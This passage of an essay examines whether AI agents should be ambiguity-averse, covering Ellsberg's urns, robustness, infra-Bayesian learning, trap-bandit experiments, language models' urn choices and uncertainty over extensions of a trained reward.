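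Once the coin has chosen red from Urn 1, the agent holds an ordinary ambiguous bet, whose worst-case chance of winning is zero if every composition is a candidate. The agent will then want to swap the bet for one on Urn 2, and someone who knows this could exploit it through a sequence of offers. An engineer can prevent the swap by programming the machine to obey the coin toss, which people find hard to do. Raiffa's objection is therefore stronger against an ambiguity-averse machine than against an ambiguity-averse person, at least when the machine can choose from bets that hedge each other.

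### When no belief is justified

In "Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?" (2009), Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argue that it isn't. In one of their examples, which Grau-Moya and colleagues repeat, someone asks "are Cydophines also Abordites?" before a talk that might explain the words. An agent that obeys Savage's axioms must act as if it had a probability for the answer, but nothing it knows supports 50% any more than 10% or 90%.

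Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler think that rationality requires justification as well as coherence. When the two conflict, an agent may do better to admit that it has no basis for a prior than to invent one to be consistent. Grau-Moya and colleagues accept that there may then be no perfectly rational decision, because the agent has to act and can't justify what it does.

Ellsberg's urn is a rather weak example for this argument. Everything the player knows about black is also true of yellow, and that symmetry is some reason to give each a probability of 1/3. The question about Cydophines lacks this symmetry, so it is a better example.

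Lacking a justified prior may excuse an agent for having no single probability, but the agent still needs a reason to assume the worst. A player could consider the same full range of candidate probabilities and value each bet by its *best* case. This player prefers black to red, since the best chances are 2/3 and 1/3, and prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", since the best chances are 1 and 2/3. These choices are the opposite of the usual ones, and this player hasn't made up a prior either.

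### Robustness instead of aversion

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, tries to justify caution without appealing to a taste for known odds. He agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the usual models of ambiguity aversion fail to explain Ellsberg's choices as rational. Relaxing the sure-thing principle makes those choices permissible but doesn't distinguish a reasoned response to ignorance from an arbitrary quirk. Unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein, he wants to keep the idea that an agent can be unsure which prior is right.

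Nehring's agent has a set of reasonable priors and prefers one act to another only if it is better under all of them, which leaves many pairs of acts unranked. Nehring adapts Pascal's wager to show how such an agent could still have grounds for choosing. Blaise can lead a secular life, which is worth −10 if God exists and 0 if not, or a religious one, which is worth 9 if God exists and −1 if not. The religious life is better if the probability of God is above 5%. Blaise thinks that anything from 0% to 10% is reasonable, so the religious life is better under some of his priors and worse under others. He finds the religious life attractive and chooses it.

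Then Nehring adds rival gods, each of whom rewards only that god's own followers. A faith is now worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does, and −1 if none does. Blaise has equally poor evidence for each of them and considers choosing a faith at random. With m faiths, if one of the gods exists, the random choice is worth

$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot 9 + \frac{m-1}{m}\cdot(-11) = -11 + \frac{20}{m}$$

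With more than 20 faiths, this is below −10, the value of a secular life if some god exists. A secular life is also better if no god exists, so the random choice is worse either way. Choosing one faith without randomizing makes sense only if Blaise gives that god at least a 5% chance, and he can't give more than 20 equally doubtful gods 5% each. Blaise therefore chooses the secular life.

Nehring calls this robustness and argues that it, rather than ambiguity aversion, is the rational response to ambiguity. A choice is robust if the agent can defend it against the other options in the same menu, so removing options the agent did not choose can change what it should do. Economists usually treat such a change as a sign of irrationality, but Nehring thinks they are wrong to do so in these cases. He also considers keeping choices consistent across menus and giving up the independence axiom instead.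 This leads him to a refined version of maxmin, which he calls a "semi-rational response to ambiguity".

The argument gives a designer mixed guidance. In the earlier choice between treatment X, treatment Y and the default action D, each treatment is worth 10 on its own reading of the trained reward and −4 on the other, while D is worth 2 on both. A random choice between X and Y is worth 3 on either reading, so robustness doesn't favor D. If we add a third reading with its own treatment and the same payoffs, a random choice among the treatments is worth only about 0.67 on every reading, and D beats it. To prefer a single treatment to D, the agent would have to give that treatment's reading a weight above 43%, and it can't give all three readings that much. But an expected-utility agent that weighted the three readings equally would also choose D, so in this example robustness leads to caution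 only where an even-handed prior does too.

Menu dependence is also a practical problem, because a designer who has tested the agent on a choice between two acts can't assume it will rank them the same way when a third is available.

### Urns made of reward extensions

The two-urn experiment can be restated as a choice for a machine. Suppose act K has a 50% chance of success whether the smile reading or the happiness reading is right. Act S is certain to succeed if the smile reading is right and certain to fail if the happiness reading is right, and act H is the reverse. These acts have the same structure as the patient's three procedures, so an agent that strictly prefers K to both S and H has made Ellsberg's choices.

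A designer should ask how much chance of success the agent would give up to keep K. If K's chance falls to 45%, every expected-utility agent will choose S or H instead. A maxmin agent, which judges each act by its worst case over the two readings, will stay with K, and would do so even if K's chance were 1%. Liking known odds is a poor defence of that choice, because the designer wants the act to succeed and doesn't care how precisely its chance of success is known.

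If the agent can commit to a coin toss between S and H, it has a 50% chance on either reading. It can then give up the 45% option without facing any ambiguity, so Raiffa's argument is decisive. If only K and S are available, the agent can't hedge by tossing a coin, and the case for K depends on whether it has a sound basis for weighting the readings.

This choice differs from a bet on Ellsberg's urns in two other ways. A bettor learns the result once a ball is drawn, but an agent may never learn which reading was right. An act chosen on the wrong reading may also do serious harm, while the worst result in Ellsberg's experiment is winning nothing. The risk of serious harm alone doesn't call for ambiguity aversion, since an expected-utility agent also avoids acts that would be very bad if they failed, as long as it gives failure enough weight.

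### Training a machine to avoid the unfamiliar

Grau-Moya and colleagues showed in 2022 that training can make an agent either seek or avoid the unfamiliar. They used urns of ten marbles, in which green marbles gave a reward of 1, red ones −1 and white ones 0. They first trained 20 agents on these colours, then trained a further agent to choose an urn using only the values those 20 gave to each option. In this second stage they added blue marbles, which had been absent from the first, and varied the reward for a blue marble between −1 and 2.

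In the test, the deciding agent chose between an urn of white marbles and an urn that could contain yellow marbles, a colour new to the whole system. The 20 agents disagreed more as the number of yellow marbles rose. The deciding agent increasingly took the safe white urn if blue marbles had cost money in training, and the urn with the yellow ones if blue marbles had paid well. The researchers trained five agents for each condition and ran them through 33,000 decisions.

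They repeated the experiment in a simple grid world, where an agent had 80 steps to collect marbles, some of which were an unfamiliar grey. Agents that had lost by picking up unfamiliar marbles in training picked up fewer of the grey ones. They also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because they had more marbles to steer around.

This was a useful demonstration that a system can detect novelty and act on it, but it doesn't show that the agents made Ellsberg's choices. Agents that had learned to expect unfamiliar marbles to lose them money would also avoid yellow ones, and a single prior can represent that expectation. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe how to rule out this kind of explanation for an urn with an unknown mix of colours, by swapping the payments for the two colours. A player who avoided the urn because it seemed to hold too few winning balls should now want it, while an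 ambiguity-averse player will still avoid it. Their experiments with unfamiliar marbles did not include this swap.

### Language models at the urn

Language models can produce the whole Ellsberg pattern without anyone deliberately training them to. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models classic psychology questions, using GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B as benchmarks. They asked each question 100 times, at a moderate level of randomness, and treated each run as a separate participant. Their ambiguity question came from Ellsberg's paper, where he asks which of two urns people would rather bet on, first for red and then for black.

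All four models gave the typical human answer to the urn question in all 100 runs. They did not agree so completely on any of the other five questions about preferences. GPT-4, for instance, always gave the expected-utility answer on loss aversion but never on the urns.

Bini and colleagues count such answers as irrational because their standard of rationality is expected utility. Their result therefore can't help decide whether the preference is rational, but it shows how closely the models reproduce the human pattern. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback is part of the reason. Ellsberg's urns may also appear many times in the models' training data, along with the usual answer. Telling the models to act as rational investors raised the share of expected-utility answers to the preference questions by only about four percentage points. The models date from 2022 to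 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested smaller and mostly newer models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball from either urn won a prize, such as $30. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo 3 chose mostly by the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem neutral.

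When allowed to reason before answering, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 came close to maximising expected value in gambles with stated odds and showed little loss aversion, yet it strongly preferred the known urn. Prompting the model to act sad made this preference slightly stronger, while adding a "sadness" signal to its internal activations made it weaker. A designer who wanted dependable caution could hardly rely on this preference.

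In this experiment only red won, so a model could have chosen the known urn because it expected the other one to contain few red balls. Tak and colleagues would have needed a second round, with black winning, to rule this out. Bini and colleagues used questions about both colours, so their evidence is better on this point.

General measures of rationality don't fill the gap. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet insurance claims to sort and Ellsberg-style urns to choose from. He modelled the probability of choosing act a as

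$$P(a) \propto e^{\alpha\,EU(a)}$$

where α is zero for an agent that chooses at random and grows as the agent more reliably picks the act with the highest expected utility. Helzner is explicit that this can't test for ambiguity aversion, because the formula assumes a single probability from the start. An agent that followed maxmin perfectly might get a low α and look merely careless.

If the two urns pay equal prizes, a model that takes the known urn both times may also just be breaking a tie, because an expected-utility agent that thinks red and black equally likely in the unknown urn is indifferent between the urns. A small premium on the unknown urn would rule this out. Suppose the known urn pays $30 and the unknown one pays $33, and the model bets once on each colour. Each bet on the known urn is worth $15. If p is the probability of red in the unknown urn, the two bets there are worth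 33p and 33(1 − p) dollars. These add up to $33, so at least one bet must be worth $16.50 or more. A model that still takes the known urn for both colours is not just breaking a tie. An experimenter could then raise the premium further to measure how much money the model will give up to avoid ambiguity.

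## Guarding against models that are wrong

A player at Ellsberg's urn doesn't know how many of the balls are black but can list every possible number. An agent in the real world can rarely list every possibility, so the truth may not be among those it considers. Researchers call this misspecification, or non-realizability. It gives designers a reason for caution that doesn't depend on a preference for known odds. An agent that averages over its models can make serious mistakes if all of them are wrong, so perhaps it should guard against the worst case instead.

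### How a Bayesian becomes sure of something false

Bayes' rule shifts probability among the hypotheses an agent starts with, but it can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that the agent's predictions about what happens under its own policy will converge to the true probabilities, but only if the agent initially gives the true environment some probability, however small.

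Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example with coin flips. The agent assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has some fixed bias, and that every bias is equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose that the coin alternates between heads and tails. The agent's prediction settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best its hypotheses allow. Now suppose that the results come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 1,023 flips, the agent has seen 341 heads and 682 tails, and it is 95% sure that the chance of tails lies between about 64% and 70%. More data makes the agent more confident but not more accurate. The next 1,024 flips are all heads, and it expects tails for the first third of them. In the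 following run, which is all tails, it expects heads for twice as many flips.

Wrong models can also lead an agent to act badly. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, imagines an agent with two actions, one of which is always worse. Some observations are more pleasant than others, and the agent experiments because it doesn't know that it has no influence over them. Then the observations start to spell out a promise in Morse code that if the agent takes the worse action until a certain turn, a long stretch of pleasant observations will follow. The agent does so, but the pleasant observations don't come. Instead, new Morse code appears, with an apology for the lie and another promise.

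With some priors, the agent is fooled by these false Morse code messages for a sizeable part of its life. Such a prior gives a fair amount of weight to hypotheses in which one of the messages is true, and includes none in which the environment keeps sending false ones. All the other hypotheses make Morse code extremely unlikely, so once the code appears, the hypotheses with a true message hold almost all the weight.

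Matolcsi admits that the prior looks contrived. The example shows that a sensible learner can do badly when the truth is not among its hypotheses, but it doesn't show that ordinary learners fail in this way.

### Why an agent inside its world meets this often

An agent that is part of the world it is learning about can't have a complete model of that world. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy explained why in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. The agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must be easier to compute than the agent itself, which means none of them can fully describe the agent. A complete model also faces a logical problem, because it would have to predict the agent's next act, and an agent that learned the prediction could do the opposite.

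The same problem comes up whenever agents model each other. If one agent has a perfect model of another, the second can't have a perfect model of the first, because it would then contain a perfect model of itself. Gelb adds that agents that rewrite their own code have this problem too, since they need some model of themselves. Even without other agents or self-reference, an exact model of the world would be too big. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that it would need an astronomically large number of states.

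A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner doesn't always need to run a hypothesis to test it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns the size of either the largest group in which every pair is linked or the largest group in which no pair is linked. Both sizes are very hard to compute for big networks. But a learner that can choose the network can tell these two possibilities apart by using one in which all n points are linked to each other, because the first size is then n and the second is 1. Someone replied in the comments that such cases are rare outside contrived examples, and that no list of hypotheses an agent could learn from in practice is likely to contain an exact description of the universe.

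That reply seems right, but it doesn't show that wrong models usually do much harm. Engineers build bridges that stand using models that are all false in some detail. The alternating coin and the coin with doubling runs both fall outside the agent's hypotheses, but only the second does much damage. An agent inside its world will nearly always have wrong models, but how often they lead to bad choices is a separate and largely empirical question.

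### Distrusting one good model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a well-known answer, which they set out at length in their book *Robustness* (2008). Their decision-maker has one model p that is probably a decent approximation but might be wrong. The decision-maker considers alternative models q, adds a penalty for each according to its distance from p, and picks the act with the best worst case:

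$$\max_a\ \min_q\ \Big\{E_q[u(a)] + \theta\,R(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

R is the relative entropy, which is small when it would take a lot of data to tell q from p. A larger θ means more trust in the model p. Suppose p gives a medical procedure a 50% chance of success, and a cure is worth 1 and death 0. When θ is 1, the worst alternative model gives the procedure about a 27% chance of success, and the procedure's value, including the penalty, falls from 0.5 to 0.38. The value stays near 0.5 when θ is very large and drops towards 0 when θ is very small.

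This rule is less of a break with expected utility than it looks. The minimum over q works out as

$$-\theta \ln E_p\big[e^{-u(a)/\theta}\big]$$

so the agent ranks acts exactly as an expected-utility agent would if it believed p outright and had a more risk-averse utility function. A designer with a single trusted model could get the same choices by changing the utilities.

The approach also needs a good p to start from. Similarly, engineers often build robust learning agents by training them in a simulation and protecting them against environments within some distance of that simulation. Appel and Kosoy object that this requires a sufficiently accurate simulation, which the designers of an agent for the open world may not have.

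### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, presented infra-Bayesianism in 2020 in a series that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They want the agent to learn and use some true properties of the world without having to find a complete model of it.

Kosoy's standard example is an endless string of zeros and ones. An agent might suspect that every even-numbered digit is zero and have no idea about the others. An ordinary hypothesis can't express this, since it has to give a probability for every digit. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a *set* of probability distributions, in this case every distribution in which the even-numbered digits are certain to be zero. The hypothesis would still be true if the odd-numbered digits came from a process no computer can imitate.

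The agent has an ordinary prior over these hypotheses and assumes the worst only inside each one. If hypothesis H_i has weight w_i, a policy π is worth

$$\sum_i w_i\ \min_{e \in H_i} E_e[u(\pi)]$$

where e ranges over the environments that H_i allows. Kosoy and Appel call whatever picks the worst environment "Murphy". The full theory attaches extra terms to the distributions so that the agent can update on evidence and still keep to its plans.

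Gelb uses a bet to show what this changes. Omega, an excellent predictor, can ask Bob either of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Bob wins $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't, and he may decline to bet. Bob is a Bayesian who thinks he has an even chance of being right on whichever question he gets, so he expects to gain 5 cents and takes the bet. But Omega predicts his answers and, if he would get either question wrong, asks him that one. Bob wins only if he would have answered both correctly, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average.

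Merely suspecting Omega wouldn't save Bob. Whatever probability he gives to "yes" on the question he hears, one of the two answers has at least an even chance, so some bet looks good. To decline, he has to let his chance of being right depend on how he answers. Gelb calls that an odd causal structure, though with a predictor in the game it is close to the truth. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a hypothesis that leaves open how Omega chooses. Whatever answers she plans to give, the set contains a way of choosing that makes her lose on average, so she declines. (If either of them could answer by tossing a coin that Omega couldn't foresee, they could bet at a profit.)

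### What the guarantee is worth

Appel and Kosoy state the guarantee precisely. In each round the agent takes an action a and gets a reward r between 0 and 1. A model M assigns each action a set of possible distributions over results, and f^M(a) is the lowest expected reward in that set. The regret against M after T rounds is the largest value of

$$T\,\max_a f^M(a)\;-\;E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

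over all environments that stay within M. In other words, they compare the agent's total with what the best action would have been sure to earn if M were all anyone knew. For two kinds of problem they prove that this regret grows roughly as the square root of T. With 100 times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round is then about a tenth as large.

One of their examples is a household robot that can predict objects well but can't assign probabilities to what people do. Suppose a true model of the objects alone guarantees the robot an average reward of 0.5, and another true model, which also includes limits on where people walk, guarantees 0.7. A robot with low regret against both must earn close to 0.7 in the long run, even if people change their habits in response to it. If people are so regular that a complete model would allow 0.9, the theorem doesn't determine whether the robot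 will do better than 0.7.

Appel and Kosoy weaken the usual assumption but don't remove it, because the true environment must still satisfy at least one of the agent's models. If it satisfies none of them, planning for the worst case those models allow gives the agent no protection.

This leads to the serious objection that a hypothesis may need an unattainable amount of detail to be useful, because it must be both true and narrow enough to have a tolerable worst case. For a self-driving car, a hypothesis that allows other drivers to do anything is certainly true, but under it someone might ram the car on any route, so the car may as well stay parked. A narrower hypothesis has to limit how often drivers swerve in fog, near schools and at junctions the car has never seen. Strictly, these limits have to hold at every step and after every possible history. Writing them down may take nearly as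 much knowledge as writing a complete model, which nobody can do.

The best reply is that the agent can have many hypotheses, some loose and some narrow, and the guarantee comes from the best of the true ones. A loose hypothesis is then a fallback when the narrow ones fail. How useful this is depends on whether the behavior of drivers or crowds has true, usable limits. Appel and Kosoy use a household robot and a self-driving car as illustrations but haven't built either, and their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Matolcsi, who spent a fellowship studying the theory, judged its general guarantees "pretty weak" in 2023 but thought it plausible that the theory was a step closer to an answer.

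Traps, meaning mistakes that the agent can't undo, are another problem. Suppose that going left on the first move leads to permanent bliss in one environment and permanent misery in another, and that going right does the reverse. No policy does well in both, and by the time the agent learns which environment it is in, it is too late to act on the information. Matolcsi points out that neither ordinary learning theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of what to do about this. Cohen and Hutter's agent gets around the problem by asking a mentor.

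### The 2026 experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. It handles only small problems in which the agent's actions don't change the situation it faces next. Most of their tests use "bandits", in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms. As a check, they first gave the agent a single ordinary hypothesis set with no ambiguity, and its choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

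In the first test with ambiguity, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism picks new probabilities within these ranges at every step, so the agent can't learn from experience. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one combination of extreme probabilities. An agent certain that the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 pulls arm 1. If they are actually 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 in expected reward per pull relative to the better arm, while the infra-Bayesian agent can never lose more than 0.3.

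This is weak support for the worst-case rule, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges also picks arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. Arm 2 averages 0.6, and the other arm averages 0.5. Even an agent that looked only at best cases would pick arm 2, whose best case is 0.8 rather than 0.7. A better test would compare arm 2 with an arm that pays between 0.45 and 0.5. A maxmin agent would choose the new arm for its higher minimum, while the Bayesian would still choose arm 2 for its average of 0.6.

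They also gave the agent Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent won't take a second, open box. The agent found the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so the problem involved no ambiguity.

The "trap bandit" is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is also either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm is a trap that occasionally loses 1,000. The published results are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trap. With those figures, the expected reward from each pull of the trap is 0.7 − 10, or −9.3.

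Aryal and colleagues ran the agents in two settings, with 99% of worlds risky in one and 1% in the other. All the agents had the same ordinary prior about which arm was better. The Bayesian agents also had a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent considered both safe and risky worlds possible but gave them no probabilities. The "greedy" Bayesian always took the arm with the highest expected reward. The other Bayesian used Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as though it were true. Regret is the expected reward an agent lost over a run compared with a policy that knew the true world.

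| Setting | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% risky | Thompson Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% risky | Thompson Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
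| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% risky | Thompson Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Each pull of the trap loses 9.6 compared with the other arm, so in the median run of the risky setting the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it once. The greedy Bayesian with a prior of 0.01 pulled it more than 60 times. It seems to have kept pulling it until it learned from the first catastrophe. An agent that pulled the trap 100 times would have about a 63% chance of a catastrophe, which is close to the observed rate.

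In the mostly risky setting, the infra-Bayesian agent and a greedy Bayesian with a correct prior have identical results. Both have fewer catastrophes and lower median regret than a Thompson Bayesian with the same prior, so the Thompson Bayesian's worse results come from Thompson sampling, not from using a prior. In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent does far worse than the greedy Bayesian, with a median regret of 39.6 against 0.4, because it avoids the better arm on almost every pull to guard against a trap that is rarely there.

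The failing Bayesian's hypotheses included the risky world all along. Only the weight on it was wrong, by a factor of 99, so the model wasn't misspecified in the strict sense. The experiment shows the harm a very bad prior can do, but the paper doesn't test a danger that was missing from the Bayesian's hypotheses.

### Would a Bayesian designer build a maxmin agent?

A designer who is perfectly comfortable with probabilities might still choose the infra-Bayesian agent from this table. Suppose the only alternative is the greedy Bayesian with a prior of 0.01, and the designer gives the mostly risky setting a probability q. If we treat the median regrets as rough averages, the infra-Bayesian agent has the lower expected regret when

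$$9.6\,q + 39.6\,(1-q) \;<\; 609.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q)$$

which simplifies to q > 39.2/639.2, or about 6%. The medians flatter the infra-Bayesian agent a little, because some of its runs went much worse than the median. Its catastrophe rate of 0.04 suggests about four pulls of the trap per run on average, for a mean regret of about 38. Using 38 instead of 9.6 moves the threshold only to 6.4%.

So the designer has an expected-value argument for building an agent that doesn't maximise expected value, even if the designer doesn't think the risky setting is likely.

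But the designer could have given the agent this probability as its prior. If the designer gives the mostly risky setting a probability of 6% and the mostly safe one 94%, the chance of a risky world is about 7%, because a few worlds in the safe setting are risky too. With that prior, the higher-reward arm is worth 0.7 − 0.07 × 10 = 0 and the other arm is worth 0.3, so the Bayesian agent also avoids the trap. In this bandit, a greedy Bayesian that starts with a prior probability of a risky world well above 4% should make the same choices as the infra-Bayesian agent and have the same regret in both settings.

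The reply also holds more generally. If the designer has probabilities that the agent can use, no agent has a higher expected value by the designer's estimate than one that maximises expected value with those probabilities. The designer also doesn't have to give up on a prior for lack of an exact figure, since priors of 7%, 20% and 90% all lead to the same behavior here.

The reply fails if the designer fears something that nobody has thought of, because the agent's list then contains no risky world to which the designer could assign the 6%. The designer could add a crude catch-all hypothesis, for example that any unfamiliar act has a 1% chance of losing 1,000. But this catch-all makes definite predictions, so experience will change its weight. Suppose the agent gives it a weight of 7% and then reads a record of 100 pulls of the better arm without a catastrophe. Such a record has a probability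 of 0.37 if the catch-all is correct, so the catch-all's weight drops below 3% and the agent starts to pull the arm. That is reasonable if the danger really is 1% a pull, but it is a mistake if the danger depends on conditions that haven't arisen yet.

Filan similarly asked Kosoy why a Bayesian couldn't just put a probability distribution over the whole set. She answered that any such distribution makes concrete predictions about the part of the world that the hypothesis was meant to leave open. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can allow anything to happen on the doubtful arm, so a record with no bad outcomes won't be evidence against it. But this hypothesis will never give the agent a reason to use the arm, however safe the arm turns out to be.

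The designer may also be unable to give the agent the intended prior. Engineers don't set a neural network's prior directly when they train it, and an agent meant to start at 7% could come out of training at 1%, which would be disastrous in the trap bandit. A maxmin agent is less sensitive to this error because the risky world only has to be on its list. But the designer would then have to get the list and the maxmin rule into the network, which may be no easier than getting the prior right.

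Finally, the designer may be unable to give a single probability for the mostly risky setting. Suppose a designer can say only that it is somewhere between 1% and 20%. The expected regret then ranges from about 6 to 122 for the Bayesian agent with the 0.01 prior, and from about 34 to 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent. The break-even probability of 6% lies inside the designer's range, so it doesn't settle which agent to choose. A designer who judges the two agents by their worst case will choose the infra-Bayesian one. But this designer is already averse to ambiguity, so the choice isn't an independent argument for making a machine averse to it too.

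Even this designer could get the same behavior in the trap bandit from a Bayesian agent with a prior of 10%. The maxmin rule is harder to replace in the earlier choice between treatment X, treatment Y and the cautious default D, because no weighting of the smile and happiness readings makes D the best act. So a designer who cares only about the payoffs in the example has a reason to want D only if they think that no weighting is justified.

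## Declining to put probabilities on reward extensions

To defend the cautious default D, a designer has to show that no weighting of the smile and happiness readings is justified. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argued in general terms that an agent can lack any basis for a probability, but with reward extensions the designer can explain more exactly why.

### Why no prior seems justified

Both readings fit the training data perfectly, so an agent that starts with odds of 60 to 40 will keep those odds no matter how many examples it sees.

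The designer might base the prior probabilities on a general principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong considers an AI trained on videos of happy people. He says that "make videos of happy people" will always be the best explanation of the training data. He believes, but hasn't proved, that "make real people happy" ranks close behind, and well ahead of anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, a prior based on simplicity and fit would rule out the absurd readings but wrongly favor making videos over making real people happy.

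Equal weights are no better, because they depend on how the designer counts the possible extensions. Armstrong describes images of two digits, one above the other, that are either both zeros, labelled "zero", or both ones, labelled "one". People see two features that could explain the label, the top digit and the bottom digit. But each curve of each digit would explain it too, so there are hundreds of such features, and reducing them to two takes human judgment.

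The number of readings can change what the agent does. Suppose the designer splits the happiness reading into "pleasure" and "contentment", which give the same payoffs for treatments X and Y and for D. With three equal weights, the smile reading gets one third instead of one half. The expected payoff of X drops from 3 to about 0.67 and that of Y rises to about 5.33, so the agent now prefers Y, even though it has no new information. The maxmin rule doesn't have this problem, because listing the same payoffs twice doesn't change the minimum.

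A human could easily say whether the designer meant smiles or happiness. Other choices between extensions may have no right answer. Armstrong points out that the old idea of hot and cold developed into two concepts, the temperature that physicists measure and the warmth that people feel. He doesn't think human value has a true essence to discover. If he is right, a weight of 60% on one extension of a value is not the probability that this extension is correct.

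*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) uses the case of Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he had known exactly what he would achieve in the war and how his mother would fare without him, the choice would not have been easy. Wang attributes this difficulty to the values themselves, not to missing information. Most philosophers who work on such cases agree, though a minority think the student simply doesn't know which option is better.

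If there is no fact for the weight to track, someone has to choose it. An agent that gives the smile reading a weight p maximises

$$p\,R_{\text{smile}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{happiness}}$$

which is also how an engineer would trade off two separate goals. Wang describes how the planning software in self-driving cars adds up safety, comfort, progress and energy use in this way. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the results are a defensible ethical judgment about who should bear the risk. Pedestrians are exposed to that risk all the same. A prior over reward extensions would be a similar choice by the designer, but it would look like a statement about the evidence.

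Researchers can sometimes leave the weights to others. In another of Wang's examples, a team simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. They identified each policy that another policy beat on some measures and matched on the rest, then let policymakers choose among the remaining ones. But an agent that has to act before anyone can supply weights needs a rule for acting without them.

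### Armstrong's conservative mix

Armstrong proposes that an agent generate several rewards that fit its training data and ask humans for the information that would best distinguish them. Where nothing justifies choosing one, the agent should maximise a conservative mix, which is high only if every reward is reasonably high. In CoinRun, the agent would run to the right-hand end and pick up the coin on the way.

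One version of the mix adds the logarithms of the rewards:

$$R_{\text{mix}} = \log R_1 + \log R_2$$

Suppose an agent has ten units of effort, and each unit can either produce 1,000 videos of happy people or make one real person happy. If the agent maximizes the average of the two counts, it produces 10,000 videos and makes nobody happy. If it maximizes the logarithmic mix, it splits its effort equally and gets 5,000 videos and five happy people. If it uses maxmin, it makes the two counts equal, so it spends almost all its effort on people and ends up with about ten of each.

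A mix works well here because it lets the agent do good under both readings at once. In the choice between X, Y and D, the only compromise is D, which does little good under either.

The agent also needs to know when the readings differ enough to matter. Armstrong suggests comparing two quantities: the average of the best scores the agent could get by pursuing each reading separately, and the best score it could get on the weighted average of the readings. For X, Y and D at equal weights, these are 10 and 3, a gap of 7. But the weights in his test come from how simple each reading is and how well it fits, so the agent still needs something like a prior to decide when to stop using one. Rough weights are enough, though. At 40 to 60, for example, the gap is still 5.6.

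### Acting on behalf of other people

The designer could also argue that the agent should be cautious because it acts for other people. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) mentions an attractive principle that someone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. The designer could extend this principle to ambiguity and make the agent as averse to unknown odds as a reasonable person could be.

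Thoma assumes that the agent knows the probabilities, and she argues that its attitude to risk should depend on whom it acts for. Suppose a rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. But if a designer's software faces the same choice in 100 separate emergencies, always taking the safe option saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. She concludes that an agent acting as a proxy for its user may be risk-averse, but one acting as a proxy for its designer or a regulator should be risk-neutral.

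Her argument for risk neutrality requires independent outcomes, so it doesn't carry over to reward extensions. The outcomes there aren't independent, because if the happiness reading is wrong for one choice, it is wrong for all of them. Suppose one designer's agents choose between X, Y and D in 100 towns. If they all choose Y, the total is 1,000 on the happiness reading and −400 on the smile reading, and adding more towns won't bring the result closer to an average.

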